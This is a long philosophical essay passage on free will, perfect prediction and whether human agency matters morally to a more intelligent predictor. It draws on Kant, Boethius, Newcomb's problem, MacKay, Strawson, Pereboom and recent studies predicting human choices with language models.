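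The philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela went further in 2025 and argued that some of these agents have "functional free will". He used List's three conditions, but asked only whether we need to assume that a system meets them in order to understand and predict it. One of his two examples was Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft* using a language model. It sets itself tasks, writes small programs to carry them out, and revises the programs when they fail. The other was an imaginary assassin drone. He argued that the only workable explanation of either is that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He didn't claim that they are conscious, or that their intentions interfere with physical causes.

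Voyager's behaviour is good evidence for part of this, because it rewrites its plan after a failure, which the repetitive wasp in the story doesn't do. But Martela's test, like List's, may depend on who is explaining the behaviour. An observer who could follow every calculation in Voyager's language model might have to deny that Voyager has functional free will. Under Drescher's test, she would only have to check whether Voyager represents its alternatives, compares them and acts on the result.

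Some critics think both tests examine the wrong thing. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that agency is a status people give each other in social life, not a property of an individual person or program, and that it can vary with the observer and the setting. They cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not. They also cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency isn't a measurable quantity. They conclude that it makes no sense to say AI systems have more and more agency.

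This view makes agency relative, but not to intelligence. The observers differ in their culture, their interests and their dealings with the machine, and none of them needs to be cleverer than the others. The study of chatbot users supports only the psychological claim that people judge differently. People might also disagree about whether a robot at a junction is comparing its options, and an engineer could inspect it and tell them who was right. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the engineer would have found a comparison, and that society must still decide whether to call it agency.

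Their other main argument is that companies have a reason to persuade the public that their products are agents, because people may then blame an obscure network for the harm it does instead of the company that built it. This is a reason to be careful with the word "agent", whoever is right about what it means. But a company doesn't escape responsibility just because its product compares options. The owner of the robot that compares options decided where to let it run, and would be responsible if it knocked someone over.

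Chai and Railton note that researchers can probe AI networks in ways they cannot probe other people. People may therefore come closer to being superior predictors of language models than of each other. Researchers could use these methods to repeat the engineer's test on the cinema agent. They might find internal states that represent what each showing would be like for the user, and that altering one of these states changes which ticket the agent buys. Or they might find that the agent always buys a ticket for the first showing listed and writes out its reasons afterwards.

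## Whether a perfect prediction takes a choice away

Suppose a superior predictor examines the engineer on Monday evening, writes "tea" on a card and locks the card in a drawer. On Tuesday morning the engineer chooses tea. The cards have been right every day for years. Many people feel that she can't really have been choosing if the answer was in the drawer all night. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and free will* (2004) describes the same worry that if someone else already knew what you would choose tomorrow, it seems you would have to choose it and deliberating would be futile.

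The worry assumes that such a card would take her freedom away, and that a predictor could always write one. Philosophers have disputed both assumptions.

### The argument from infallible foreknowledge

Theologians faced this problem long before anyone imagined a brain scanner, because many of them believed both that God knows the whole future and that people choose freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) sets out the argument against them in ten steps. Shortened and applied to the engineer, it goes like this:

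1. Yesterday, an infallible being believed that she would choose tea tomorrow.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what happened yesterday, including that belief.
3. An infallible being can't hold a belief that is false, so if it believed that she would choose tea, she will.
4. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact guarantees another, then nobody can do anything about the other fact either.
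5. So she can't do anything about the fact that she will choose tea.
6. Someone who can't do otherwise doesn't act freely.
7. So she won't choose tea freely.

Philosophers broadly agree that the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

The argument requires a predictor that cannot be wrong, and ordinary knowledge of the future doesn't meet that condition. A lecturer may know that classes begin on a certain date, even though a flood could have proved her wrong. Such knowledge doesn't force anything to happen, so List's friends don't threaten his freedom by knowing that he won't order wine. A predictor that merely happens to have been right every time so far doesn't threaten it either, because its record matters to the argument only if something guarantees it.

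The Roman philosopher Boethius tried to answer the argument in the 520s, in a dialogue between himself and a woman who represents Philosophy. LitCharts' study guide *The Consolation of Philosophy* explains that her answer relies on conditional necessity. If you know that a man is walking, he must be walking, but your knowledge doesn't make him walk. Similarly, if God knows that the engineer will choose tea, she will, but it doesn't follow that she has to.

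This is correct, but it doesn't refute the argument above, which depends on God's belief being in the past, where she can't change it, and not on God's knowledge making her choose tea. Boethius therefore also needed his other idea, that God is outside time. In *The Consolation of Philosophy*, he wrote that a supreme intelligence can have definite foreknowledge of things that are not certain to happen, because it knows them without the limits of human reason. On his view, God sees all of history at once, so God held no belief yesterday and the argument's first step is false.

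Critics reply that the engineer would have no more control over a timeless belief than over a past one. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen added that a timeless God could still put something into time, such as a stone slab created today and inscribed with what van Inwagen will do at nine o'clock on a certain morning in 2034. He called it a "Freedom-denying Prophetic Object". Even if Boethius's reply worked, it would apply only to God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the puzzle returns if we replace God with "Gud", an infallible being who does exist in time. The superior predictor also exists in time, and its card is much like van Inwagen's slab.

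### Whether the card depends on the choice

Origen, a third-century Christian theologian, held that God knows about future events because they are going to happen, and not the other way round. Several recent philosophers have used this idea to argue in reply that the past is beyond our control only where it doesn't depend on what we do later. On this view, God's belief about the tea depends on the engineer's choice, so it isn't fixed in the way last week's weather is.

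Patrick Todd tested this reply by imagining that God punished a man yesterday for something the man will do tomorrow. The punishment depends on the act just as God's belief does, yet it seems absurd that the man could still avoid the act after being punished for it. Some defenders of the reply answer with time travel stories, which leave people less sure that the whole past is fixed. In another example, an alarm sends its signal back in time, so the police are already on their way to a bank because a teller is about to press the button. It is hard to see how she could still decide not to press it unless the alarm is faulty, and an infallible being makes no errors.

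Whoever is right about God, the reply doesn't apply to a predictor like Laplace's intellect, which works out tomorrow from today rather than seeing it. Its card and the engineer's choice both depend on her state and surroundings on Monday evening. Similarly, a barometer falls before a storm arrives, but neither causes the other, because both depend on air pressure.

This comparison fits the usual incompatibilist answer that a prediction is at most a sign that earlier events had already fixed the choice. The argument from foreknowledge works even without a predictor. In a deterministic world, we can replace yesterday's infallible belief with yesterday's complete physical state, which is also in the past and also guarantees the choice of tea.

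Todd argued in 2022 that the same is true of God. He accepts that the argument shows a foreknown act is unfree, but he attributes the lack of freedom to whatever causes must have been in place for God to know about the act. John Martin Fischer and Ryan Wasserman replied in 2025 that a constraint on freedom need not be a cause. If being free means being able to add something to the past as it actually was, then a past belief that can't be false limits what anyone can add. Their dispute makes little difference to the engineer, because a predictor that calculates depends on such causes anyway.

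A compatibilist can instead reject the sixth step. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt described cases in which someone acts on her own but couldn't have done otherwise. In a typical version, Black wants Smith dead and has secretly put a device in the brain of Jones, who hates Smith. If Jones were about to decide against killing Smith, the device would make her decide to kill him. She decides to kill him on her own, so the device never intervenes. Most people think she is responsible, although she apparently had no alternative.

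David Hunt finds the same idea in Augustine and applies it to foreknowledge. God's belief plays no part in explaining why the engineer chooses tea, and if we took it away, everything else would stay the same. So if the belief leaves her without an alternative, she is a counterexample to the sixth step, just as Jones is. This is also a good reply to the worry about the card, which we could take away without changing anything else, but it doesn't answer the worry about determinism, because without the state of her brain on Monday, nothing would be left to explain her choice.

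### Kant's eclipse

Kant made the best-known claim that a person could be both predictable and free in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. He thought that if we had deep enough insight into a man's character, and knew all his motives and everything that might influence them, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse of the sun or moon, and could still maintain that he is free.

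Kant despised Hobbes and Hume's solution, although the sentence sounds like something either of them might have written. On their view, as he described it, an action is free if its causes lie inside the person, in ideas and desires. He pointed out that by this standard a clock moves its hands freely, since nothing outside pushes them. He called the view a "wretched subterfuge" and said it would leave people with no more freedom than a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up. He thought it made no difference whether the causes were ideas or springs if they all went back to a time the person could no longer control. Kant therefore agreed with incompatibilists that if people were only what they appear to be in time, they would not be free.

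Kant held that time belongs to the way things appear to us, not to things as they are in themselves. A thief's action, as it appears in time, follows necessarily from earlier causes. But the thief also exists as a thing in himself, outside time, where nothing comes before his decision. His whole character, with everything it leads him to do, is the appearance of a free cause. Kant concluded that the thief can rightly say he could have chosen not to steal.

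Kant also imagined an observer who could see more than the one who calculates the eclipse. This observer would perceive the man as he is in himself, and would see that the whole chain of his moral conduct depends on his own spontaneity. It would therefore find that the belief in free will is true, unlike Einstein's more perfect intelligence, which would smile at that belief.

This solution has serious drawbacks. Kant admitted that humans have no such perception, and that we know we are free only because we are aware of what the moral law requires of us. He also conceded that his account was hard to make clear, though he doubted that anyone had a better one. Someone who thinks that people exist only in time can't adopt the sentence about the eclipse on its own, because Kant thought it would be false if they did.

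### Omega's two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969, a predictor called Omega acts on its forecast of a player's choice. The player faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. Omega has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. Omega is nearly always right.

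Some people say she should take both boxes, because the money is already there or it isn't, nothing she does now can change that, and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone. This reasoning is close to the second step of the argument from foreknowledge. Others say she should take only the closed box, because players who do so nearly always leave with $1 million.

Players who take only the closed box would win more on average even if Omega were only slightly better than chance. If Omega is right with probability *q* whatever a player chooses, those who take only the closed box win an average of *q* × $1,000,000, and those who take both win an average of $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000. The first amount is larger whenever *q* is above 0.5005.

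Both groups advise the player, and so treat her as someone who has a decision to make. They disagree about whether her decision can count as a reason to expect a different past. Alvin Plantinga made the related claim that a person may have the power to do something such that, if he did it, God would have believed something else. This doesn't mean the person could change the past, since there would only ever have been one past, with a different belief in it. Omega's forecast is easier to understand because it depends on how the player reasons. If she were the sort of person to take both boxes, Omega would have found that out.

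An incompatibilist can answer that people also give advice in a deterministic world, where it is one more cause of what the listener does. So the problem doesn't prove that the player is free, but it does show that Omega's success depends on her deliberation. If she didn't compare the two options and act on the result, Omega's method of predicting her would fail.

Omega may be unable to predict her choice correctly, however, if she can look inside the closed box before deciding. Suppose she has decided to take both boxes if the million is there and only the closed box if it isn't. If Omega predicts that she will take one box, it has to put the money in, and she takes both. If Omega predicts that she will take both, it has to leave the box empty, and she takes only the closed one. Either prediction is wrong, even though Omega knows exactly how she will react to what she sees.

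### Forecasts that the subject can read

A very simple machine can do the same thing. It has a lamp and a slot for a card that predicts whether the lamp will be on or off in a minute. The machine reads the card and sets the lamp to the opposite state. Even if the superior predictor knows every wire in the machine, more intelligence would not help it put a correct card in the slot, because the machine makes either prediction false.

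Pollsters have a milder version of this problem. If they announce that a candidate will win easily, some of her supporters may stay at home. In 1954, Herbert Simon studied the problem for elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied it for social events in general. They showed that a forecaster who knows how people will react can still publish a correct forecast if the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast.

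Suppose that the chance that someone will do something is 0.8 minus half the probability that the forecaster announces.

| Announced probability | Actual chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.675 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.53 | about 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

Low forecasts turn out too low and high ones too high. A correct forecast *p* has to satisfy *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*, which gives a *p* of about 0.53. A correct forecast always exists if the reaction changes smoothly with the announcement. The actual figure can't be below an announced 0 or above an announced 1, so the announced and actual figures must be equal somewhere from 0 to 1.

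No announced probability is correct for the lamp machine because its reaction changes abruptly. If it turns the lamp on for any announced probability below 0.5 and off for any other, the actual chance that the lamp is on jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals the announced one. If the machine instead tossed a fair coin whenever the number on the card was exactly 0.5, that prediction would be correct.

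The solution also gives the forecaster less than the superior predictor wanted. A forecast of 0.53 is useful for planning for a million voters, but it is of very little use for predicting what one person will do.

None of this limits a predictor that keeps its prediction to itself. If the card stays in the drawer, it can't affect the lamp, and the predictor can work out what the lamp will do from whatever else goes into the slot. A second predictor could even foresee what the lamp would do after the first one puts in its mistaken card. So the machine is perfectly predictable to anyone who withholds their prediction, and the engineer might be too.

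### Porridge or prunes

The British brain scientist Donald MacKay thought the difference between a forecast kept secret and one shared with the person choosing could settle the dispute about free will. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he asked his readers to imagine choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast while a super-observer studied their brains. If the observer showed them a forecast, they might contradict it, because the forecast was based on the state of their brains before they read it, and reading it would change that state. If the observer tried to allow for this change, it would also have to allow for the effects of that adjustment, and so on without end.

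MacKay proposed that voluntary actions differ from involuntary ones in whether a prediction must still hold once you know it. Once a sneeze has gone far enough, someone could hand you a note saying that you are about to sneeze, and you would sneeze anyway. But a prediction of your voluntary action is not bound to remain valid once you have it, because you can reconsider. He thought this would be true even if the brain were completely deterministic.

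He also thought that indeterminism would not help someone who wanted to be responsible for her choices. If the state of her brain before a decision reflects what she is thinking, her choice is rational because it is closely connected to that state. A random event in her brain might give her a new idea or remind her of a forgotten fact. But if randomness affected the decision itself, she would feel less in control of it.

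Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani's result shows that MacKay's series of allowances is not always endless. Suppose a man likes to do whatever people expect of him. He will have porridge if the observer says "porridge" and prunes if it says "prunes". Either forecast would come true, so the observer need only pick one.

MacKay's answer to cases like this depends on a more careful version of his argument. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, traces it to a talk MacKay gave, probably in 1952, to a small London club of scientists that included Alan Turing. MacKay had been wondering what it would be like to inspect one's own brain. A person could not see some states of her own visual system, because seeing them would change them. He then realised that the same must be true of whatever part of the brain stores her beliefs. If she came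 to believe a complete and up-to-date description of that part, it would change, and the description would be out of date. Coghill mentions one of MacKay's illustrations, a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, which produces a howl that feeds on itself.

In a 1960 paper and several later works, MacKay applied this to forecasts. He said a statement has an unconditional claim to your assent only if you would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it. The time of tonight's sunset has such a claim, because the sun will set then whatever you think. A forecast of the engineer's choice may have the same claim on a detached observer, but it has no such claim on her until she has decided. Even the man who goes along with every forecast would be right to believe "porridge" only because believing it would lead him to have porridge. If he disbelieved it and had prunes, he would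 be right to disbelieve it. MacKay concluded that the outcome is not inevitable for the person choosing, even if it is for the people watching her.

### Replies to MacKay

The philosopher C. J. F. Williams objected that one person may be unable to accept a truth that everyone else can accept. "You are mistaken in thinking that it is Tuesday" may be true, but you can't believe it while you still think that it is Tuesday. We don't usually call such a statement true only for other people, and Williams held that whatever is true for anybody is true for everybody. MacKay answered by reserving the word "true" for statements that hold for everybody. He called the forecast "valid" for isolated observers and "logically indeterminate" for the agent until after the event.

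J. W. N. Watkins also disliked the idea that something could be true for one person but not another. Their exchange led MacKay to concede that the agent has no reason to deny that distant observers have correctly predicted his choice. If the agent thought he could falsify their secret expectations, he would be "deluding himself".

William Hasker, an incompatibilist, proposed a forecast that includes the prediction that the agent will believe it. MacKay replied that the agent would still make no logical mistake by disbelieving it, since his disbelief would make it false. Hasker answered that no possible forecast could then meet MacKay's standard, so the argument was true but empty. Coghill makes a similar point with a hotel breakfast. If an observer told Coghill he was about to have a full English breakfast without beans, he would believe it and it would come true, because he would never have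 beans with one. He may be logically free to disbelieve the forecast, but he isn't able to, and MacKay's own definition of freedom required the agent to be able to falsify any prediction.

Coghill also thinks the argument as MacKay left it commits the modal fallacy, which usually means confusing what follows necessarily from something with what is necessary in itself. He believes a version stated in terms of possible worlds would avoid the fallacy.

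MacKay's test seems both too broad and too narrow. The lamp machine passes because it can falsify any forecast put into its slot, but few people would say that it acts voluntarily. Coghill's breakfast seems voluntary, yet it fails the test because an observer could tell him the forecast without making it false. The test also misses the incompatibilist's worry, which is about what Monday's brain state had already fixed, not what someone could tell the engineer. MacKay conceded that a silent observer could read that brain state correctly.

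The claim that survives is close to McCarthy's point that a choice stays open for the agent until she has finished deciding, however intelligent the observer is. A child secretly watching the agent through the kitchen window may correctly predict her choice, but even the most intelligent predictor is no longer guaranteed to be right once it starts talking to her.

### Limits on calculating a decision

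In *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012), the physicist Seth Lloyd explained why deciders can't in general foresee their own decisions. He built on Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. The reasoning is close to that of the lamp machine. Suppose a method could work out in advance what any decider will decide. Someone could then build a decider that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. The method would be wrong about that decider, so no method works for all of them.

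Lloyd added that even when a decision is certain to arrive within a fixed time, predicting it generally takes at least about as many steps as making it. He thought this explains why people feel free, since someone who reasons her way to a decision usually has to finish reasoning before she knows what it will be, even in a deterministic world. A thermostat decides when to turn on the heating, but it has no model of itself with which to try to predict what it will do.

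These results concern methods that work in every case, so they don't rule out a predictor that foresees most decisions, or all the decisions of a particular person. They also measure computation in steps rather than seconds, so a predictor with a faster computer could go through the engineer's reasoning step by step and have the answer before she does.

But the predictor would first need to know the state of a person's brain. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether physics allows anyone to learn that state without destroying or greatly disturbing the brain. Quantum theory rules out making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, and measuring such a state generally changes it. These limits won't prevent prediction if a person's choices depend only on something like the strength of the connections between nerve cells, because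 a future scanner could read those. But if tiny molecular events sometimes grow until they determine whether a nerve cell fires, a scanner might never get enough detail.

Aaronson regarded this as an open scientific question. He pointed out that ordinary chance would not be enough for freedom, since we can give exact odds for the decay of a radioactive atom and nobody thinks that atoms are free. He suggested that people might be unpredictable in the Knightian sense, with no reliable odds at all, if some of the relevant quantum states have survived undisturbed since the early universe. He presented this idea as speculation and didn't claim that such unpredictability would amount to free will.

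If Aaronson's speculation is right, no physical observer, however intelligent, could predict people perfectly. No observer could then guarantee that the card correctly predicted the engineer's choice, but being unpredictable would not by itself make the choice more her own.

### How well researchers can predict people now

Existing predictors are a long way from either limit. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. They tested it on people whose data it had not seen. Given the task description and a person's earlier choices, Centaur assigned a probability to each possible next choice.

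They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person actually chose, the same kind of score that Orseau and colleagues used for the triangle. A perfect predictor would score 0. Centaur scored about 0.44, the language model it was built from scored 0.58 without the extra training, and existing psychological models designed for the particular tasks scored 0.56. Centaur's score corresponds to giving a typical actual choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the psychological models.

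We shouldn't expect a model of this kind to reach 0, because people who face the same choice twice often choose differently. Park and colleagues measured this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time. The model was about 85% as accurate as the people themselves, compared with about 71% for a version given only facts such as their age and sex.

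The 81% is a ceiling only for a predictor limited to the earlier answers. The superior predictor could exceed it because it would also know what had changed in those two weeks. A model can also score highly without capturing much of what makes someone different from her neighbours, because many survey questions have a popular answer and the model can get them right by giving it.

Both projects dealt with surveys and laboratory tasks that offered few options, and the options usually mattered little. Their results are no evidence that anyone could predict what a particular person will do next year, and they can't show whether human choices are determined.

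### What people say about perfect predictors

Psychologists and philosophers have also asked ordinary people about perfect predictors. In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) told American students about a supercomputer that can deduce everything that will happen from the laws of nature and the present state of the world. Twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, it deduces, correctly as always, that he will rob a certain bank at a certain time. Other students read that Jeremy saves a child or goes jogging.

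| What Jeremy does | Students who said he acted of his own free will | Students who said he could have chosen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 76% | 67% |
| Saves a child | 68% | 38% |
| Goes jogging | 79% | 43% |

Most students also thought he deserved blame for the robbery (83%) or praise for the rescue (88%). They seem to have thought that a perfect prediction did not take away his free will. Many apparently thought he was free even though he couldn't have chosen otherwise, as Frankfurt thought about people like Jones.

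In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Knobe got a different result with a description that mentioned no predictor. In their Universe A, every event, including every decision, is completely caused by earlier events, so it has to happen as it does. When they asked in general terms whether anyone in this universe could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no. But when they described a man there who kills his wife and children to be with his secretary, 72% said he was fully responsible. Nichols and Knobe suggested that the emotional reaction to the crime distorts people's judgement. In 2014, Feltz and Cova combined many such studies and found that emotion made only a small difference.

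Another explanation is that people misunderstand determinism. Murray and Nahmias argued in 2014 that people who deny responsibility in Universe A often also think that what people there want and believe has no effect on what they do. That belief is closer to fatalism than to determinism.

Responses to a scenario about a brain scanner fit this explanation. In *It's OK If "My Brain Made Me Do It"* (2014), Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter described a woman called Jill who wears a scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict everything she decides, including how she will vote, before she is aware of deciding. Most participants still said that she voted of her own free will. They were much less willing to say so when the neuroscientists used the equipment to change her decision, because the neuroscientists were then interfering with her reasons rather than only knowing about them.

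The surveys can't establish whether Jill is free, and they may not show what people think about a perfectly predictable choice. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols argued in 2017 that many participants don't accept the scenario as written. They bring in their own belief that a decision isn't settled until someone makes it, and assume that the scanner's prediction could still have been wrong. If so, the participants who call Jill free are judging a choice that nobody could have predicted with certainty.

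## Whether human agency can matter morally to a mind that predicts it

Suppose the scanner could not have been wrong about Jill, and she still voted of her own free will. The neuroscientists could accept both and still ask why her choice should matter to them. They probably have an answer, since they vote too and would be angry if someone ignored their votes. A superior predictor doesn't live among people as one of them, so it is less clear why it should care what anyone chooses.

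*Agency is bugs and uncertainty* ends by briefly suggesting that deliberate choice, free will and the ability to consent and take responsibility are "useful, if illusory, concepts" for someone who lives among her intellectual peers and wants them to see as much agency in her as she sees in them. If so, holding each other responsible is a convenient arrangement among peers, and a mind that could predict all of them would have no reason to join it.

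A commenter replied that someone who can examine a mind in detail, or even edit it, can still think it deserves moral consideration. The commenter was glad that moral status doesn't depend on "an attribution that I can only make in ignorance", because it would be devastating if it did.

This expresses relief more than it gives an argument, but there is an argument for it. If a person's moral status shrank as others came to understand her, the people who knew her best would owe her least. A woman who can finish her husband's sentences after forty years of marriage would have weaker duties to him than a stranger on the bus does. Duties do depend on some relative facts, such as whether two people are strangers, but people owe more to those they know well. A defender of the post could say that even the wife understands too little of her husband to lower his status. But she understands far more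 than the stranger does, so her duties should already be a little weaker, and nobody thinks they are.

The same commenter suggested that when people rightly treat something as a person, they recognise that it makes decisions in light of social norms and how others will react. Shouting at a beeping smoke alarm is useless because the alarm can't take the shouting into account, whereas a person usually can. On this account, anyone who holds a person responsible is already predicting that moral criticism can affect what she does, and a better predictor could be more confident of this.

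### Resentment and its suspension

In *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher Peter Strawson (1963) tried to reconcile two groups of philosophers, whom he called optimists and pessimists. Optimists thought blame and punishment would still make sense if determinism were true, because both make people behave better. Pessimists thought nobody could deserve either unless determinism was false. Strawson said he didn't know exactly what the thesis of determinism was, but he thought the optimists were nearly right. In his view, they had forgotten how much people care about each other's attitudes and intentions.

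A man who treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her may hurt her as much as one who does it out of contempt, but she will resent the second man in a way she wouldn't resent the first. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings and the love that two adults feel for each other. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason 2013) describes them as responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show towards each other and themselves. They include feelings on other people's behalf, such as the indignation someone may feel on seeing a man bully a stranger, and feelings about oneself, such as the guilt the bully may feel later.

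Strawson then asked what leads people to give these attitudes up. Some excuses, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", remove only the resentment. If the woman accepts one, she believes that the man meant her no harm, but she still sees him as a responsible adult whom she could resent on another occasion. Other pleas are about the man himself. If he has delusions, acts compulsively or is a child, she will tend to drop all her reactive attitudes towards him and take what Strawson called the objective attitude. She then sees him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. She may fear him, pity him or even love him, but she can't resent him or be grateful to him, and she can only pretend to reason with him.

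People sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults too, whether to decide on a policy, out of curiosity, or as a refuge from "the strains of involvement". Strawson thought nobody could keep it up for long. He was tempted to describe the tension between the two attitudes as one "between our humanity and our intelligence", but decided this would distort both notions. In a footnote he allowed that people might be closer to purely rational if the objective attitude dominated their dealings with each other, but added that it wouldn't necessarily be rational to choose to become like that.

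### Whether knowing more is a reason to stop blaming

According to Strawson, people never take the objective attitude towards someone because they have concluded that his behaviour was determined in a sense in which all behaviour might be. When they take it because of his condition, it is because he is in some way incapable of ordinary relationships with other adults. Strawson didn't discuss predictability, but his cases suggest that it isn't the reason either.

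Parents may find a child hard or easy to predict at any age, but they gradually come to hold him responsible as he grows up. A mother may have no idea what her two-year-old will do next, and still not resent it when he drops her phone in the bath. Twenty years later she may know exactly what excuse he will give for being late to dinner, and still resent it. Strawson pointed out that parents can't treat a young child as fully responsible or as not responsible at all. He thought it would be grotesque to explain the gradual change in their attitude by supposing that the child's behaviour becomes less determined. The child becomes able to understand what other people expect of him and to care about it, and his parents respond to this whether or not they can foresee what he will do.

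A psychoanalyst suspends blame to help the patient reach a point where suspending it is no longer necessary. Strawson wrote that people naturally call this restoring the patient's freedom, and that it means getting him to act from conscious purposes. By the end of a successful treatment, the analyst presumably understands the patient better than before but has less reason to take the objective attitude.

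The nurses mentioned in the LessWrong post, who learn to think of a difficult patient as an algorithm that needs debugging, may have two different reasons for doing so. A patient who is delirious after an operation can't help what he shouts, so resenting it would be a mistake. A patient who is merely rude could behave better, but the nurse does her job better and goes home less upset if she doesn't take it personally. An hour later she may be furious with a colleague who is just as rude and predictable. She can switch attitudes without learning anything new about either of them, so her calm with the rude patient doesn't come from discovering that he isn't responsible for his behavior.

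Greater knowledge can matter morally because it can reveal an incapacity that others have missed. Suppose a scan shows that a tumour has destroyed a man's ability to control his temper. His friends have blamed him for months, and will probably stop when they see the scan. A superior predictor might find many hidden conditions like this, and conclude that people blame each other unfairly far more often than they think. But the tumour excuses the man regardless of what any observer knows, so his friends were mistaken when they blamed him.

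To conclude that everyone is incapable of responsibility, the predictor would have to find an incapacity, such as an inability to understand criticism or to change in response to it. It would instead find that most adults can understand criticism and change in response, however unreliably. Strawson answered a similar worry about determinism by saying that abnormality can't be the universal condition. He admitted that this dismissal was in a sense too easy, and it is, because an incapacity could be universal even if an abnormality can't, just as everyone in a village could be deaf.

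Strawson's argument gives less reason to think that the predictor should feel anything about what people do. He thought it practically inconceivable that a theory could make humans give up ordinary relationships. If they did have a choice, he thought they should decide by what human life would gain or lose. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes two common interpretations of his argument and doubts that either prepares a reader for what Strawson wrote. The first is that people are psychologically unable to abandon the reactive attitudes altogether. The second is that nobody can question a whole practice using notions that the practice itself constitutes.

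Neither interpretation gives an outsider a reason to take up the practice of blame. A Martian might be able to live without resentment because it never felt any. It might also study blame as an anthropologist studies a religion she doesn't share. If fairness is part of the practice, the Martian couldn't object from outside that blaming people is unfair, but it wouldn't have to blame anyone either.

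A consequentialist defence of blame, which justifies the practice by its results, is even less persuasive to an outsider. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as partly a consequentialist. If good results were the only reason for holding people responsible, a predictor with a more effective way to get them would have no reason to keep the practice, much as the LessWrong post suggests. Strawson didn't think they were the only reason, and wrote that people's practices "do not merely exploit our natures, they express them". That explains why people care about responsibility, but a mind with a different nature would need some other reason to take human choices seriously.

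### Respect, interests and desert

Kant offered such a reason, and meant it to apply to every rational being. He held that rational nature exists as an end in itself, so everyone must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life*, a 2025 paper on synthetic biology, quotes this principle and concludes that synthetic humans with rational capabilities and personhood would have the same worth as anyone else. On this view, a being's worth depends on whether it can set itself aims and act for reasons. The engineer can do this even if someone else foresees which reasons she will act on. Kant thought that a man could still be free even if his conduct were as calculable as an eclipse.

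On Kant's view, a mind that can reason about what to do has duties, so the predictor's intelligence would help to bring it under the moral law, which is the opposite of what people fear. But Kant's confidence in human freedom rested on his doctrine that people also exist outside time. Anyone who rejects that doctrine but still thinks people are owed respect has to show that the ordinary ability to act for reasons is enough to deserve it.

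A different view starts from a sentient being's interest in running its own life, which doesn't require much rationality. A hen that scratches about for food beside a full trough seems to want to scratch for its own sake. Even if a farmer could predict every scratch, the hen might still mind being put in a cage. People's interest in running their own lives is much larger because it extends over years and includes careers, friendships and beliefs. Thwarting that interest makes them worse off, no matter what anyone knew beforehand.

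However, one familiar argument for letting people make their own choices does depend on the observer. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary adults know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone who might want to interfere. A superior predictor would know the engineer's better than she does, so this argument would no longer count against interfering with her choices. Mill also argued that a person's own way of arranging her life is best partly because it is her own, and knowing more about her does not weaken that argument.

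Free-will sceptics think that human choices matter even though nobody deserves blame for them. The American philosopher Derk Pereboom, for example, denies that anyone has the control needed to deserve to suffer just for knowingly doing wrong, whether or not the suffering would do any good. He thinks that determinism would rule out this control and that chance events in the brain wouldn't supply it. His position is close to that of the "moral sceptic" in Strawson's lecture, who thinks responsibility makes no sense whether or not determinism is true. Strawson answered that such sceptics, like the optimists and pessimists, had tried to turn something people feel into an intellectual theory.

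Pereboom compares dangerous criminals to people who carry a deadly disease through no fault of their own. A society may quarantine the carriers to protect everyone else, but it may not make them more miserable than it has to. What criminals choose still matters, because their choices determine whether other people get hurt, and because they may choose to change. Pereboom also thinks most of what is valuable in human relationships could survive without resentment. A woman whose friend betrays her can be sad, tell him he did wrong and hope he will behave differently, without thinking he deserves to suffer.

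If sceptics about free will are right, nobody deserves praise or blame, including the predictor. It would be right not to resent people, and they would be equally right not to resent it or each other. Scepticism therefore doesn't support the view that responsibility exists among peers but disappears when a more intelligent observer arrives. Nor does it undermine consent, because a patient who refuses an operation has an interest in deciding what happens to her body whether or not she deserves praise or blame.

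### An agency too slight to count

The predictor could accept that people have agency and that agency matters, but think people have too little of it to matter much. McCarthy held that a chess program has a little free will and a person has a lot. A mind that could quickly survey millions of possible careers might place people closer to the chess program than McCarthy did.

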